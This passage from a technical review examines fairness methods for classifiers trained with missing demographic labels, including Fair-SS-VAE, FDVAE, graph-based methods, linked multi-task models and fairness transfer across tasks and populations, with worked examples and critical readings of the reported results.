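Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Risks for Group-Conditionally Missing Demographics*, argue that only the outcome predictions should respond to the fairness term, while the group head should estimate people's groups as accurately as possible. They enforce this by stopping the gradient, a standard operation that here treats the group probabilities as constants when training computes how to lower the fairness term. In the notation above, this sets the expression for q to zero and keeps the expression for d. Training can then lower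 the term directly only by changing the model's decisions.

An organisation could get the same protection by fitting the attribute classifier first and holding its predictions fixed, but the two tasks would no longer share an encoder. With a shared encoder, the fairness term still adjusts the encoder through the outcome head, which can change the group head's predictions. The group loss corrects the resulting errors only for people whose group is recorded.

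The same problem arises with missing outcomes. The equal opportunity gap compares groups among people who would repay, so a model that filled in missing outcomes itself could shrink the gap by changing its predictions of who would repay. Jiang and colleagues instead fill in missing outcomes with a separate classifier that has no fairness term.

### What a blank answer reveals

If members of one group leave the question about their group blank more often than members of the other, a blank is evidence about the person's group. Suppose 100 applicants have the same features and 40 of them are in group 2. If 80% of group 2 and 40% of group 1 leave the question blank, the blanks come from 32 people in group 2 and 24 in group 1. Someone who left a blank then has a 32/56, or 57%, chance of being in group 2, compared with 40% for all 100 applicants.

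Among the 44 people who answer, 8 belong to group 2. An attribute classifier trained on their answers alone would therefore learn that applicants like these have an 18% probability of belonging to group 2. It would apply that figure to the people who left the question blank, whose true probability is 57%.

Jiang and colleagues' model, Fair-SS-VAE, makes this correction with withholding rates that it learns from the data. For each group, it multiplies

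Pr(group given features) × Pr(answer given group)

where the answer can be a group or a blank, and then scales the results to add up to one. The model is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each person's features and then reconstructs them. Fair-SS-VAE uses the person's group and outcome in the reconstruction, so even an unrecorded row contains some information about group. If the people who left blanks mostly have features typical of group 2, the model can infer that group 2 withholds more often.

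The model can also allow for false answers. In principle it could then swap the meanings of the two groups, so Jiang and colleagues start from the assumption that false answers are rare.

This approach can handle group labels that are missing not at random, but only if the chance of a missing label depends only on the group. If refused applicants in group 2 leave the label blank more often than approved ones, as in the lender's 3-point example, a single withholding rate for group 2 is wrong for both refused and approved applicants.

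### Averaging over sampled groups

The fairness term in Fair-SS-VAE uses the group probabilities without rounding them:

1. Draw a group for each person from their probabilities, keeping recorded groups as they are.
2. Draw an outcome for each person whose outcome is missing.
3. Calculate the chosen gap in the completed data.
4. Repeat this N times and average the gaps.

This resembles multiple imputation, except that it happens during training. It works with any fairness measure that a developer can calculate from complete data.

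Jiang and colleagues proved how many draws are enough. If the gap always lies between 0 and 1, the probability that the average is off by ε or more is at most

2 × exp(−2Nε²)

By this formula, estimating the average gap to within 1 point with 95% confidence would take about 18,400 draws, whatever the size of the dataset. Jiang and colleagues used 100, which guarantees accuracy only to within about 14 points. However, the formula allows for gaps that swing between 0 and 100 points from one draw to the next. With 10,000 people, random group labels would typically move the gap by about 1 point, so an average of 100 draws should be accurate to about a tenth of a point.

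More draws cannot correct wrong probabilities. Fair-SS-VAE also draws group and outcome separately, so more draws cannot correct the equal opportunity gap if the two are related among people with the same features.

### Tests on Adult and CelebA

Jiang and colleagues tested the model on Adult, with gender and then race as the sensitive attribute, and on 50,000 CelebA photographs, with gender as the sensitive attribute and "attractive" as the outcome. They hid 25% of the outcomes and tested three levels of missing group labels. At the highest level, they hid the labels of 40% of one group and 80% of the other; at the medium level, 20% and 40%; and at the lowest, 10% and 20%. None of the methods used group labels in testing.

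Across a range of fairness weights, Fair-SS-VAE generally gave smaller equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps than three other methods at similar accuracy. These were MFD trained on predicted groups and outcomes, FairRF, which used age as a proxy, and FairDA, which adapts a group classifier from rows where the group is recorded to rows where it isn't. FairDA usually came second. Fair-SS-VAE did not have the same advantage over a version of MFD that had every true group and outcome.

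These results are stronger evidence for the whole model than for the shared encoder, because Jiang and colleagues did not compare the model with CGL or with the same fairness term applied to groups from a separate classifier. They also hid outcomes at random, whereas a lender's missing outcomes are those of the people it refused.

The version without the stopped gradient usually did worse, though it sometimes did better when few group labels were missing. That fits the explanation above, because training has fewer guesses to distort when more labels are recorded. But this version also used the main model to fill in missing outcomes, which may explain part of the difference.

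The table shows how well Fair-SS-VAE recovered the withholding rates. Each cell gives the rate for the group that withheld less, then the rate for the group that withheld more.

| | Most hidden | Medium | Least hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 40%, 80% | 20%, 40% | 10%, 20% |
| Adult, gender | 43%, 86% | 32%, 35% | 11%, 28% |
| Adult, race | 39%, 82% | 30%, 42% | 17%, 25% |
| CelebA, gender | 34%, 67% | 8%, 44% | 16%, 29% |

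The model always identified which group withheld more, but some of its estimates of the withholding rates were 12 or 13 points off. How much a blank changes the probability that a person belongs to a group depends on the ratio between the two groups' rates, which was really 2 to 1 at every level. With the true rates, someone with a 40% chance of belonging to the group that withheld more rises to 57% after leaving a blank. With the medium-level estimates, the figure would be 42% for gender on Adult and 79% on CelebA. The model would therefore have missed nearly all of the information in the blank on Adult and overstated it on CelebA.

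### Separating group information from the rest

*Towards Fairness with Limited Demographics via Disentangled Learning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) presents a related model, FDVAE. It splits the representation into a part related to the sensitive attribute and a part unrelated to it, and infers missing groups from the related part alone, to keep other characteristics, such as race, from distorting predictions of gender. Training penalises the strongest correlation that a pair of small networks can find between the two parts, to keep them separate. FDVAE predicts the outcome from both parts, measures the gap between groups by weighting people by their group probabilities, and stops the gradient to those probabilities.

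The published formula for the final fairness term appears to contain a mistake. It uses predictions from a separate classifier that has no fairness constraint, so the term would not affect the main model's decisions. The code presumably differs from the formula, because removing the term made the model clearly less fair.

In the tests, gender was the sensitive attribute. Wang, Wu and colleagues hid it for 20% of the favoured group and 10% of the other, and then for 40% and 20%. The table compares FDVAE with whichever of the six other methods had the smallest demographic parity gap.

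| Dataset | FDVAE gap (points) | FDVAE accuracy | Best rival's gap (points) | Rival's accuracy | Hidden groups guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6.8 | 84.1% | 8.4 (FairRF) | 82.9% | 66–68% |
| COMPAS | 9.1 | 65.2% | 9.5 (FairDA) | 61.2% | 67–70% |
| CelebA | 10.7 | 82.7% | 11.5 (FairDA) | 84.1% | 62–64% |

FDVAE had the smallest gap each time, but on COMPAS and CelebA its lead was within the variation between runs. It also had an information advantage because it could use at least 60% of each group's labels, while five of the six competing methods do not use recorded groups.

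FDVAE's guesses about missing groups were poor. On Adult, labelling everyone male would do about as well, since about two-thirds of the people in the dataset are men. FairDSR's attribute classifier was right 85% of the time on Adult and 83% on CelebA. Separating the two parts of FDVAE's representation helped, since accuracy fell by 4–7 points without it. But because so many groups were recorded, much of FDVAE's fairness may come from the recorded labels rather than the guesses.

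### Methods for networks of people

Some datasets also record links between people, such as friendships. A graph neural network builds each person's representation partly from the representations of people linked to them. People are often linked to others in their own group, which makes missing group labels easier to infer but also brings group information into the predictions.

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) present FairGLite in *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information*. It first trains its group encoder on the recorded groups and then freezes it, so the fairness term cannot alter the group guesses even indirectly. A second stage learns to mask the parts of each representation that differ between groups, giving more weight to people whose group is more certain. In their tests, they hid 40% of the training group labels completely at random, although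 they warn that disadvantaged groups may disclose less often.

*Fair Graph Learning with Limited Sensitive Attribute Information* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) introduces FGLISA, which divides the representation much as FDVAE does. It trains the group predictor first and stops the gradient afterwards. The method assumes that nothing in the data causes the sensitive attribute, and that the attribute affects the true outcome only through a person's features and links. The reason given for the second assumption is that an attribute such as gender should not directly influence a hiring decision. But a model learns from past decisions, and the assumption is false where employers discriminated directly.

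The table gives demographic parity gaps in points, with accuracy in brackets. Credit contains credit card holders, and its sensitive attribute in FairGLite's tests is age. The sensitive attribute is region for the Pokec datasets, which come from a Slovak social network, and country for NBA, which contains basketball players.

| Dataset | Unconstrained graph network | FairGLite | FGLISA |
|---|---|---|---|
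| Credit | 11.7 (78.1%) | 3.5 (74.3%) | 5.8 (75.8%) |
| Pokec-z | 7.5 (69.9%) | 3.1 (67.1%) | 2.7 (69.5%) |
| Pokec-n | 8.4 (68.9%) | 2.3 (68.9%) | 1.6 (67.3%) |
| NBA | 6.3 (66.8%) | 3.2 (72.3%) | not tested |

Both methods cut the gap by about half or more in every dataset where they were tested, usually losing no more than a few points of accuracy. The table doesn't reliably show which method is better, because the test conditions probably differed. Another method, FairGKD, had a gap of 3.8 points on Credit in FairGLite's tests and 6.6 in FGLISA's. The NBA result is also very uncertain, because the dataset has only 403 players and the gap varied between runs by more than its own size.

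*Fair Graph Machine Learning under Adversarial Missingness Processes* (Lina and Silva, 2023) goes further than stopping the gradient. Its method, Better Fair than Sorry (BFtS), trains the part that fills in missing groups to make the fairness term as large as possible, while the classifier learns to make it small. In the paper's small example of credit decisions, the gap between genders is 25 points among people whose gender is known. It falls to 9 points if each missing gender is copied from the majority of a person's neighbours, and rises to 47 in the worst case, which is the kind of case BFtS trains against.

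Lina and Silva also hid the group labels of the people with the fewest links, for whom graph networks tend to be least accurate. When fewer than half of the group labels were recorded, ordinary imputation consistently understated how strongly group and outcome were related, while BFtS rarely did. However, the BFtS classifier may lose accuracy by closing a gap that exists only in the worst-case guesses.

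## Fitting linked models for each group

Multi-task learning can also treat each group as a separate task. The lender then fits one repayment model per group and links the models, so that each can learn from the other group's data.

Separate models are useful when a feature relates to the outcome differently in different groups. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, give an extreme example in which one feature predicts the outcome perfectly in both groups, but in opposite directions. Two separate models would make no errors, while the most accurate single model is right about everyone in the larger group and wrong about everyone in the smaller one. Adding group as an input does not solve this for a linear model, because the feature still has only one weight.

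However, a small group may not have enough data for its own model. In simulations with three groups, *To Pool or Not To Pool* (2024) found that a common model almost always predicted better for the two smaller groups than separate models did. A separate model predicted better for the smallest group at the largest sample size, when that group had about 1,640 people. If only a fifth of them had a recorded group, the separate model would have about 330 people to train on.

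### Shared weights and a deviation for each group

Oneto, Elders and colleagues (2018), in *Taking Advantage of Multitask Learning for Fair Classification*, propose a compromise for linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Their method learns a shared list of weights, w(0), and a list for each group, w(g), which is the shared list plus a deviation. Training minimises

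θ × shared loss + (1 − θ) × group loss + ρ × [λ × |w(0)|² + (1 − λ) × average of |w(g) − w(0)|²]

where

- the shared loss is the prediction loss of w(0), averaged within each group and then across groups
- the group loss is the loss of each w(g) on its own group, averaged across groups
- |w|² is the sum of the squared weights
- ρ (rho) sets the strength of the penalties
- θ (theta) and λ, both between 0 and 1, set the balance between the shared and group-specific parts (λ is not the weight of a fairness term here)

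The last penalty pulls each group's weights towards the shared ones. Suppose the shared weight on income is 3, but fitting group 2's data alone would give a weight of 1. If we simplify the group loss to (w − 1)² and the penalty to c × (w − 3)², the best weight is (1 + 3c)/(1 + c). This is 1 with no penalty, 2 when c is 1 and 2.5 when c is 3.

When θ and λ are both 1, only the shared weights matter, so the method produces a common model. Oneto and colleagues state that setting both to 0 produces separate models, but the formula above, from the 2019 conference version of *Taking Advantage of Multitask Learning for Fair Classification*, does not quite do this. It still penalizes deviations from w(0), so the groups' models continue to affect each other. The preprint uses |w(g)|² instead of |w(g) − w(0)|², which does give separate models at 0 but also removes the link between the groups at every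 other setting.

The formula also pulls every group's weights towards the shared weights with the same strength, regardless of the group's size, because each group's loss is an average over its members. A group of 200 people needs to rely on the shared weights more than a group of 20,000 does, but the same ρ and λ apply to both.

### The equal opportunity constraint

Oneto and colleagues replace true-positive rates with average scores, which makes the constraint linear. Let u(g) be the list of average feature values among members of group g whose true outcome is positive. For two groups, the constraint on the group models is

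w(1) · u(1) = w(2) · u(2)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For a common model, the constraint becomes w(0) · (u(1) − u(2)) = 0.

Suppose the features are income and years in a job, and that among people who would repay, these average 5 and 4 in group 1 and 4 and 3 in group 2. If group 1's model gives both features a weight of 1, its average score is 9. Group 2's model can match this with weights of 1.5 and 1. A common model with both weights at 1 would give averages of 9 and 7. A common model can equalise the averages only if its two weights are equal and opposite, such as 1 and −1, which would count either income or job experience against applicants. Group models can meet the constraint while losing less accuracy, though equal average scores do not guarantee equal approval rates.

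### Choosing a model by predicted group

Group-specific models require each applicant's group at the time of the decision, but it may be missing, or the law may forbid using it. Oneto and colleagues therefore train a random forest to predict group from the other features, then apply the linked model for the predicted group. They also retrain the linked models on predicted groups, so that each model learns from the kind of people it will later be applied to.

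They claim that this treats individuals equally, because people with similar features get similar decisions whatever their true groups. People with identical features do get the same decision, but two nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of the group predictor's boundary. Suppose group 1's model gives both applicants a score of 0.7 and group 2's model gives both 0.5. If one applicant has a 51% probability of belonging to group 1 and the other has 49%, the first would score 0.7 and the second 0.5. Averaging the two models' scores, weighted by group probability, would avoid this jump, giving 0.602 and 0.598.

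Equal treatment is also doubtful when the features reveal the group. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that a rule that first infers a person's group from the features should be no less legally suspect than one that uses the group directly.

When the features only partly reveal group, a fairness constraint can affect individuals arbitrarily. Lipton and colleagues simulated an employer that had hired purely on work experience, where women had less experience on average. A model trained to equalise hiring rates without seeing applicants' gender gave weight to hair length. It rejected some short-haired women whom the unconstrained model would have hired, and helped some long-haired men. Choosing a model by predicted gender could also produce arbitrary effects, since a short-haired woman might get the men's model.

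A predicted group can also add only so much accuracy. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, proved that, with unlimited data, separate models help the worst-off group most when the groups have similar features but different relationships between features and outcome. For example, if applicants with the same features repay 80% of the time in group 1 and 40% in group 2, the best single estimate for both is 60%, which is 20 points off for each. Separate models would be right for both, but a predicted group can't help here, because applicants with the same features always get the same prediction. If the features fully reveal the group, a flexible common model can learn each group's pattern, and separate models add nothing.

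Predicted groups can still improve a linear model, because switching between two sets of weights makes it more flexible. The gain may have little to do with group membership. A fair test would compare the method with a single model for all groups that has similar flexibility.

### Results on Adult and COMPAS

Oneto and colleagues tested the methods on Adult and on COMPAS data about violent reoffending. They shortlisted settings with accuracy above 97% of the best accuracy, then chose the one with the smallest equal opportunity gap. The table shows results with gender as the sensitive attribute. Accuracy is the average of the two groups' accuracies, and the gap is given in points in brackets. "Linked, shared part" means using w(0) for everyone.

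| Model | Group used | Adult, no constraint | Adult, constraint | COMPAS, no constraint | COMPAS, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | True | 80.2% (11) | 75.7% (3) | 76.1% (15) | 71.5% (3) |
| Separate | True | 74.5% (18) | 69.7% (8) | 70.7% (19) | 66.1% (8) |
| Linked, shared part | True | 83.4% (13) | 81.8% (6) | 78.1% (12) | 76.5% (3) |
| Linked, group models | True | 90.0% (14) | 88.3% (4) | 84.5% (15) | 83.0% (4) |
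| Common | Predicted | 78.4% (9) | 73.7% (2) | 74.6% (12) | 70.1% (3) |
| Separate | Predicted | 73.0% (14) | 68.0% (6) | 69.3% (17) | 64.7% (6) |
| Linked, shared part | Predicted | 82.3% (9) | 80.7% (1) | 77.3% (10) | 75.9% (1) |
| Linked, group models | Predicted | 89.1% (9) | 87.4% (1) | 83.7% (9) | 82.3% (1) |

The paper swaps the labels for true and predicted groups when it describes its settings, but its final comparison makes sense only with the labels as shown here. The text also says that separate models did better than the common one, but the results show the opposite.

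The linked group models were the most accurate in every column. The constraint lowered their accuracy by less than 2 points, compared with about 4.5 for the common model, which is consistent with the example above. Using predicted groups lowered accuracy by about another point and reduced the gap from 4 points to 1.

Linking helped small groups most. The next table shows accuracy on Adult by race, with true groups and no constraint.

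| Group | Approximate number in training data | Common | Separate | Linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 27,800 | 86.7% | 89.7% | 93.2% |
| Black | 3,100 | 83.5% | 83.5% | 92.8% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,000 | 82.3% | 65.2% | 92.1% |
| Native American | 330 | 82.1% | 48.5% | 92.0% |
| Other | 260 | 81.2% | 47.5% | 92.1% |

Overfitting would explain why separate models collapsed in the smallest groups, but the improvement from linking is so large that it is hard to believe. For men, accuracy rose from 78.8% with a separate model to 92.8% with a linked one. Both models are linear and use the same features, so linking can help mainly by reducing overfitting, and a model trained on about 21,800 men should overfit only slightly. For comparison, FairDSR and FDVAE reached at most about 85% on Adult.

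The race results for the two datasets are also almost identical, although the tasks and populations differ. Without the constraint, the common, separate and linked models scored 80.3%, 67.4% and 91.8% on Adult, and 80.2%, 67.3% and 91.7% on COMPAS. These results need replication before anyone relies on their size.

### Does a poor group predictor make decisions fairer?

Oneto and colleagues suggest that the gap shrank because a poor group predictor acts as a random choice between the group models. They found that the predictor identified gender correctly for 87.3% of people overall, but only 75.4% of those closest to the line between a positive and a negative decision. Guessing would be right only 50% of the time, though, so the choice was far from random.

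A truly random predictor would not explain the result either. If it assigned groups by coin toss, each predicted group would be a random half of the data, so both models would learn nearly the same weights and the constraint would hold almost automatically. The outcome would be close to that of an unconstrained common model, which had a gap of 11 points on Adult.

If a lender instead trained the models on true groups and tossed the coin only when making decisions, the coin toss could create a gap in true-positive rates. Suppose each model approves 80% of the people in its own group who would repay, so there is no gap when each group gets its own model. Suppose also that group 1's model approves 60% of such people in group 2, while group 2's model approves 95% of them in group 1. If a coin toss picks the model for each applicant, the true-positive rate becomes 87.5% for group 1 and 70% for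 group 2, a gap of 17.5 points.

Measurement is another possible explanation for the smaller gaps in the predicted-group rows. The paper does not make clear whether these gaps are between true groups or predicted ones. On Adult, the predictor's published error rates imply that gaps between predicted groups would be about 0.71 times the true gaps, if the predictor's errors are unrelated to the decisions. The unconstrained gaps of 11, 18 and 14 points for the common, separate and linked group models would then measure about 8, 13 and 10. The reported gaps are 9, 14 and 9, so part of the apparent improvement could come from using predicted groups instead of true ones to measure the gaps.

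### When only some groups are recorded

In these experiments, every person in the training data had a recorded group. Oneto and colleagues predicted the group to avoid needing it at decision time, not to fill gaps in the data. There seems to be no published test of linked group models trained on data where only some people's groups are recorded, but the formulas show what would change.

In the earlier example where 50% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 disclose, the lender has 3,000 recorded people from group 1, 800 from group 2 and 6,200 with no recorded group. It could train the shared weights on all 10,000 people by replacing the shared loss with a plain average of everyone's losses, and fit the deviations on only the recorded rows. This would be an advantage over separate models, which cannot use the 6,200.

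The constraint would still depend on who disclosed. In the example with income and years in a job, suppose the members of group 2 who disclose earn more than the rest, so their average income is 5, while the whole group's is 4. Weights of 1.2 and 1 then appear to satisfy the constraint because they give group 2 a recorded average score of 9, but the average across the whole group is 7.8.

The lender could instead predict the missing groups, but each model would then learn from a mixture of both groups. With the 80% proxy, 27% of the people labelled group 2 belong to group 1. If the ideal income weights are 3 for group 1 and 1 for group 2, and the groups are otherwise alike, the two models would learn weights of about 2.7 and 1.5. The difference between the weights shrinks from 2 to 1.2, by the same factor of 0.584 as the measured gap. These weights suit the people the proxy will later assign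 to each model, but not applicants who state their true group.

Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, studied that last case, where group labels are unreliable in training but correct when decisions are made. They analysed the method of Hardt and colleagues, which adjusts a model's decisions differently for each group. They proved that the method cannot increase the gap between groups in either true-positive or false-positive rates if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same true group and outcome, errors in the group labels must be unrelated to the original decision. Second, for each outcome, the two groups' label error rates must add up to no more than 100%, with neither reaching 100%. If either condition fails, the adjusted decisions can be less fair than the original ones.

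### Falling back on a common model

If an applicant withholds their group, a lender can use a generic model that ignores group instead of guessing it. Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared these options in *Participatory Personalization in Classification*. In data on 7,797 intensive-care patients, grouped by age and HIV status, the generic model had an error rate of 21.7%. A model that used the patients' true groups had an error rate of 20.7%, but this rose to 29.4% when a nearest-neighbour method guessed the groups. On five other clinical datasets, guessing changed the error rate by less than 1.5 percentage points, and on one of them the error rate fell.

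Joren and colleagues instead give the generic model's prediction to anyone who withholds their group, and ask for the group only where knowing it improves accuracy. In linked models, the shared weights already provide a suitable fallback for these people.

*Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar rule to whole groups. It uses a group's own model only if that model is at least as accurate as the common one on validation data. This guards against overfitting in small groups, but the comparison requires people whose group is recorded. If the lender set aside a fifth of its 800 recorded people in group 2, an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the lender could easily pick the worse model.

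### Groups that the model finds for itself

Some later methods estimate group membership while fitting the model. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) assumes that people belong to hidden groups, each with its own linear model. The hidden groups need not match race or sex. The method estimates each person's membership probabilities from selected sensitive attributes, so it still needs those attributes as inputs.

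*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) covers the case where sensitive attributes are unavailable. Its method estimates hidden groups and removes the variation associated with them from the features of a single model. According to the paper, errors in the estimated groups may limit the protection for the true groups.

Mixture-of-experts models also contain several predictors, called experts, and a gating network sets how much each one contributes for a given person. *Fairness-Aware Mixture-of-Experts via Subgroup Reweighting and Gate Regularization* (Hwang, 2026) treats routing by group as a source of bias, whereas Oneto and colleagues do it deliberately. When some groups are much larger than others, the gating network can send whole groups to a few experts. Hwang gives under-represented groups more weight in training and adds a regularization term that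 spreads people across the experts. The reweighting requires group labels, so missing labels would affect this method too.

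## Borrowing group labels from another task or dataset

A lender may have many group labels for mortgages but none for car loans. Multi-task learning lets the lender use the mortgage labels for car loans. The lender trains a shared encoder with a separate head for each kind of loan, and applies a fairness term only to the mortgages. If this term makes the encoder drop information that produces a gap between groups of mortgage applicants, the car-loan head can't use that information either.

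### A fairness term on the second task

Aguirre and Dredze (2024), in *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, tested this idea on text. Their training minimises

target-task loss + second-task loss + λ × ε(second task)

The target task has no group labels and the second task does. The measure ε (epsilon) is the largest value of

|ln( Pr(Ŷ = d given Y = y and A = g) / Pr(Ŷ = d given Y = y and A = h) )|

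over every decision d, every true outcome y and every pair of groups g and h. It is zero when the equalized odds gap is zero. Among people who would repay, our lender refuses 20% of group 1 and 35% of group 2, and ln(35/20) is 0.56. The other ratios are closer to 1, so ε is 0.56. Because the measure uses ratios, small rates can dominate it. Error rates of 1% and 2% give 0.69, which is worse than the lender's score.

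The fairness term acts on the encoder and the mortgage head but not on the car-loan head. Training can therefore lower the term by changing the mortgage head alone, which leaves the car-loan predictions unchanged. The car-loan loss also pushes the encoder to keep any information that helps predict repayment, whether or not it widens the gap.

### Results within one domain

Aguirre and Dredze paired tasks from the same domain. The first pair used intensive-care notes from a Boston hospital, with gender as the sensitive attribute. One task was to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, and the other was to identify the patient's medical conditions (phenotyping). The second pair used social media, with race as the sensitive attribute, and the tasks were to detect hate speech in the HateXplain dataset and to classify the sentiment of tweets. A third pair used online reviews.

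They compared four ways of training: each task alone, with and without a fairness term based on its own group labels, and both tasks together, with and without a fairness term on the second task. They also tested BLIND, which needs no group labels. It gives less weight to examples that a second classifier can easily predict the main model will get right, because the main model may be using shortcuts on them.

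The table shows ε for the target task, with F1 in brackets. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. A perfect score is 100.

| Training | Hate speech | Tweet sentiment | Death in hospital | Phenotyping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no fairness term | 1.58 (71.3) | 0.33 (76.4) | 0.25 (62.1) | 0.28 (53.6) |
| Alone, own group labels | 1.63 (71.5) | 0.28 (76.5) | 0.22 (65.1) | 0.26 (52.9) |
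| Together, no fairness term | 1.45 (69.9) | 0.37 (76.2) | 0.17 (65.6) | 0.27 (53.3) |
| Together, fairness term on second task | 0.80 (70.4) | 0.28 (75.5) | 0.19 (64.0) | 0.21 (53.0) |
| BLIND | 1.15 (70.4) | 0.30 (77.6) | not tested | not tested |

Borrowing labels lowered ε in all four tasks compared with training each task alone without a fairness term, and F1 never fell by more than a point. But for hospital deaths, training the tasks together without a fairness term did slightly better on both measures, so the borrowed labels didn't help there.

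The most striking result is for hate speech, where the largest ratio between two groups' rates fell from about 4.9 to 2.2. But the test set has only 681 posts, divided among five groups, and about 35 of them concern Hispanic people. If a fifth of those are harmless, as in the test set overall, the model's error rate on harmless posts about this group is based on about seven posts. Going from one error to two would double that rate, raising its logarithm by 0.69, nearly as much as the total improvement of 0.78 in the logarithm of the ratio.

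### Does the fairness term transfer knowledge about groups?

The two social media datasets define groups differently. HateXplain uses the groups that posts target, while the tweet data uses two dialects of English as proxies for the writer's race. Even so, a term that narrowed the gap between dialects also narrowed the gap between targeted groups.

The same thing happened across domains. Aguirre and Dredze kept tweet sentiment as the target task and changed the second task. With either review task, where the groups combined gender and age, ε fell from 0.33 to 0.23. It fell to 0.25 with hospital deaths and 0.28 with hate speech. Only phenotyping failed to help, leaving ε at 0.32. They think this may be because the joint model was poor at phenotyping, which would have given the fairness term little useful to act on.

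Closing a gender gap on hospital notes should not teach a model much about dialects on Twitter, so a more general effect seems more likely to explain the improvement. Aguirre and Dredze suggest that the fairness term works partly as a regulariser, which discourages overfitting. They published no results for joint training without a fairness term on the cross-domain pairs, so joint training alone may explain some of the improvement.

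Training the tasks in sequence lost most of the benefit. When Aguirre and Dredze first trained on tweet sentiment with the fairness term and then on hate speech without it, ε was 1.42, compared with 0.80 for simultaneous training. The second round of training could change the encoder again. Freezing the encoder after the first round prevented this and lowered ε to 0.60, but F1 dropped to 63.4. They attribute the lower ε to the model performing worse for every group.

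This makes the method harder to use when another organisation holds the group labels. That organisation could not simply hand over a fair encoder for the lender to retrain, because both datasets must be available in the same training run. Wang and colleagues also note in their survey that, in such arrangements, the main organisation may be unable to check or debug the group labels.

### Combining two datasets that record different attributes

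A model can treat men and women equally, and younger and older people equally, yet still disadvantage younger women. Preventing this usually requires data that record both attributes for the same people. Aguirre and Dredze instead trained a model on two review tasks together, with a fairness term for gender on one and for age on the other, then measured ε across all four combinations of gender and age.

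| Training | Review sentiment | Review topic |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no fairness term | 0.95 | 1.42 |
| Alone, both attributes recorded | 0.77 | 1.04 |
| Together, no fairness term | 0.89 | 1.52 |
| Together, one attribute recorded in each dataset | 0.58 | 0.82 |

F1 fell by less than half a point from the first row. The result is encouraging, but two single-attribute terms can't guarantee fairness for the combined groups. Suppose the four groups are the same size, and the true-positive rate is 60% for younger women and older men and 80% for older women and younger men. The average is 70% for each gender and each age group, so neither term measures a gap, even though the rates for the combined groups differ by 20 points.

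### Choosing a model without the target's group labels

The way Aguirre and Dredze chose their models is a serious weakness in all of these results. They trained models with many settings and chose those without a fairness term by F1 alone. For the versions with a fairness term, they chose the model with the lowest ε on the target task's validation data, provided its F1 was at least 95% of the ordinary model's. Choosing by ε requires group labels for the target task, which a real user of the method would lack. It also favours the fair models in the comparison, since the other models were not chosen for low ε.

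In an appendix, Aguirre and Dredze repeated the choice using ε on the second task instead. The table shows the resulting ε on the target task. The other rows differ slightly from the main results.

| Model | Death in hospital | Phenotyping | Review sentiment | Review topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no fairness term | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 1.42 |
| Together, no fairness term | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 1.10 |
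| Together, fairness term, chosen with target groups | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Together, fairness term, chosen without them | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 1.11 |

Without the target task's group labels, the method was less fair than training on the target task alone in two of the four tasks, and less fair than joint training with no fairness term in three. A model's fairness on the second task evidently did not reliably indicate its fairness on the target task. The appendix does not cover hate speech, where the method had its largest success. On this evidence, an organisation with no group labels for its target task has little reason to expect that adding the fairness term will make joint training fairer. Aguirre and Dredze recommend checking fairness on the target task wherever possible.

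### Moving between populations

Other methods borrow labels for the same task from a different population (the source) and apply them to the population of interest (the target). Coston, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes*, consider a lender expanding into a new market where it has no repayment records. They propose two methods, prevalence-constrained covariate shift (PCCS) and target-fair covariate shift (TFCS). Liang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Classification via Domain Adaptation*, propose FairDA for a target population where outcomes are recorded but group membership is not. Each method assumes that something is the same in both populations.

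| Method | Where groups are recorded | Where outcomes are recorded | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCCS | Source | Source | The chance of repayment for people with the same features |
| TFCS | Target | Source | The chance of repayment for people with the same features |
| FairDA | Source | Target | The distribution of features within each group |

### Reweighting the source

PCCS and TFCS both weight the source data to resemble the target data. If a certain kind of applicant makes up 10% of the old market and 30% of the new one, each such applicant in the old data gets a weight of three.

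PCCS then changes these weights as little as possible until the groups' weighted repayment rates are within a chosen distance of each other, while keeping each group's total weight fixed. Suppose the two markets have the same mix of applicants, so every weight starts at 1. In the old market, 4,000 of 6,000 people in group 1 repaid, and 2,000 of 4,000 in group 2. The smallest change that brings the rates within 5 points of each other gives group 2's repayers an average weight of 1.23 and its defaulters an average of 0.77. This raises group 2's weighted repayment rate from 50% to about 62%, compared with 67% for group 1. A model trained with these weights tends to give the two groups more similar scores.

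TFCS can measure the gap in the new market directly, because comparing the groups' average scores requires group labels but not outcomes. It trains a model on the old market, measures the gap in the new one, works out how the weight on each person in the training data affects that gap, then adjusts the weights and retrains. The same procedure could not target equal opportunity, because nobody knows yet who in the new market will repay.

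Coston and colleagues tested the methods on American health-spending data and on mobile-phone loans in two East African countries. In the health data, the source was people earning less than $21,000 and the target was everyone else. They divided people into four groups, by race and gender in the health data and by age and gender in the loan data. They also tested an older method by Kamiran and Calders, which reweights the source for fairness without adapting it to the target. The table gives the largest difference between any two groups' rates of positive decisions in the target, with AUC in brackets.

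| Method | Health spending (points) | Mobile loans (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 30.2 (0.799) | 8.1 (0.642) |
| Adapting to the target only | 21.1 (0.786) | 7.2 (0.639) |
| Kamiran and Calders | 18.5 (0.799) | 7.7 (0.640) |
| PCCS | 14.3 (0.788) | 3.3 (0.630) |
| TFCS | 3.4 (0.708) | 4.4 (0.639) |

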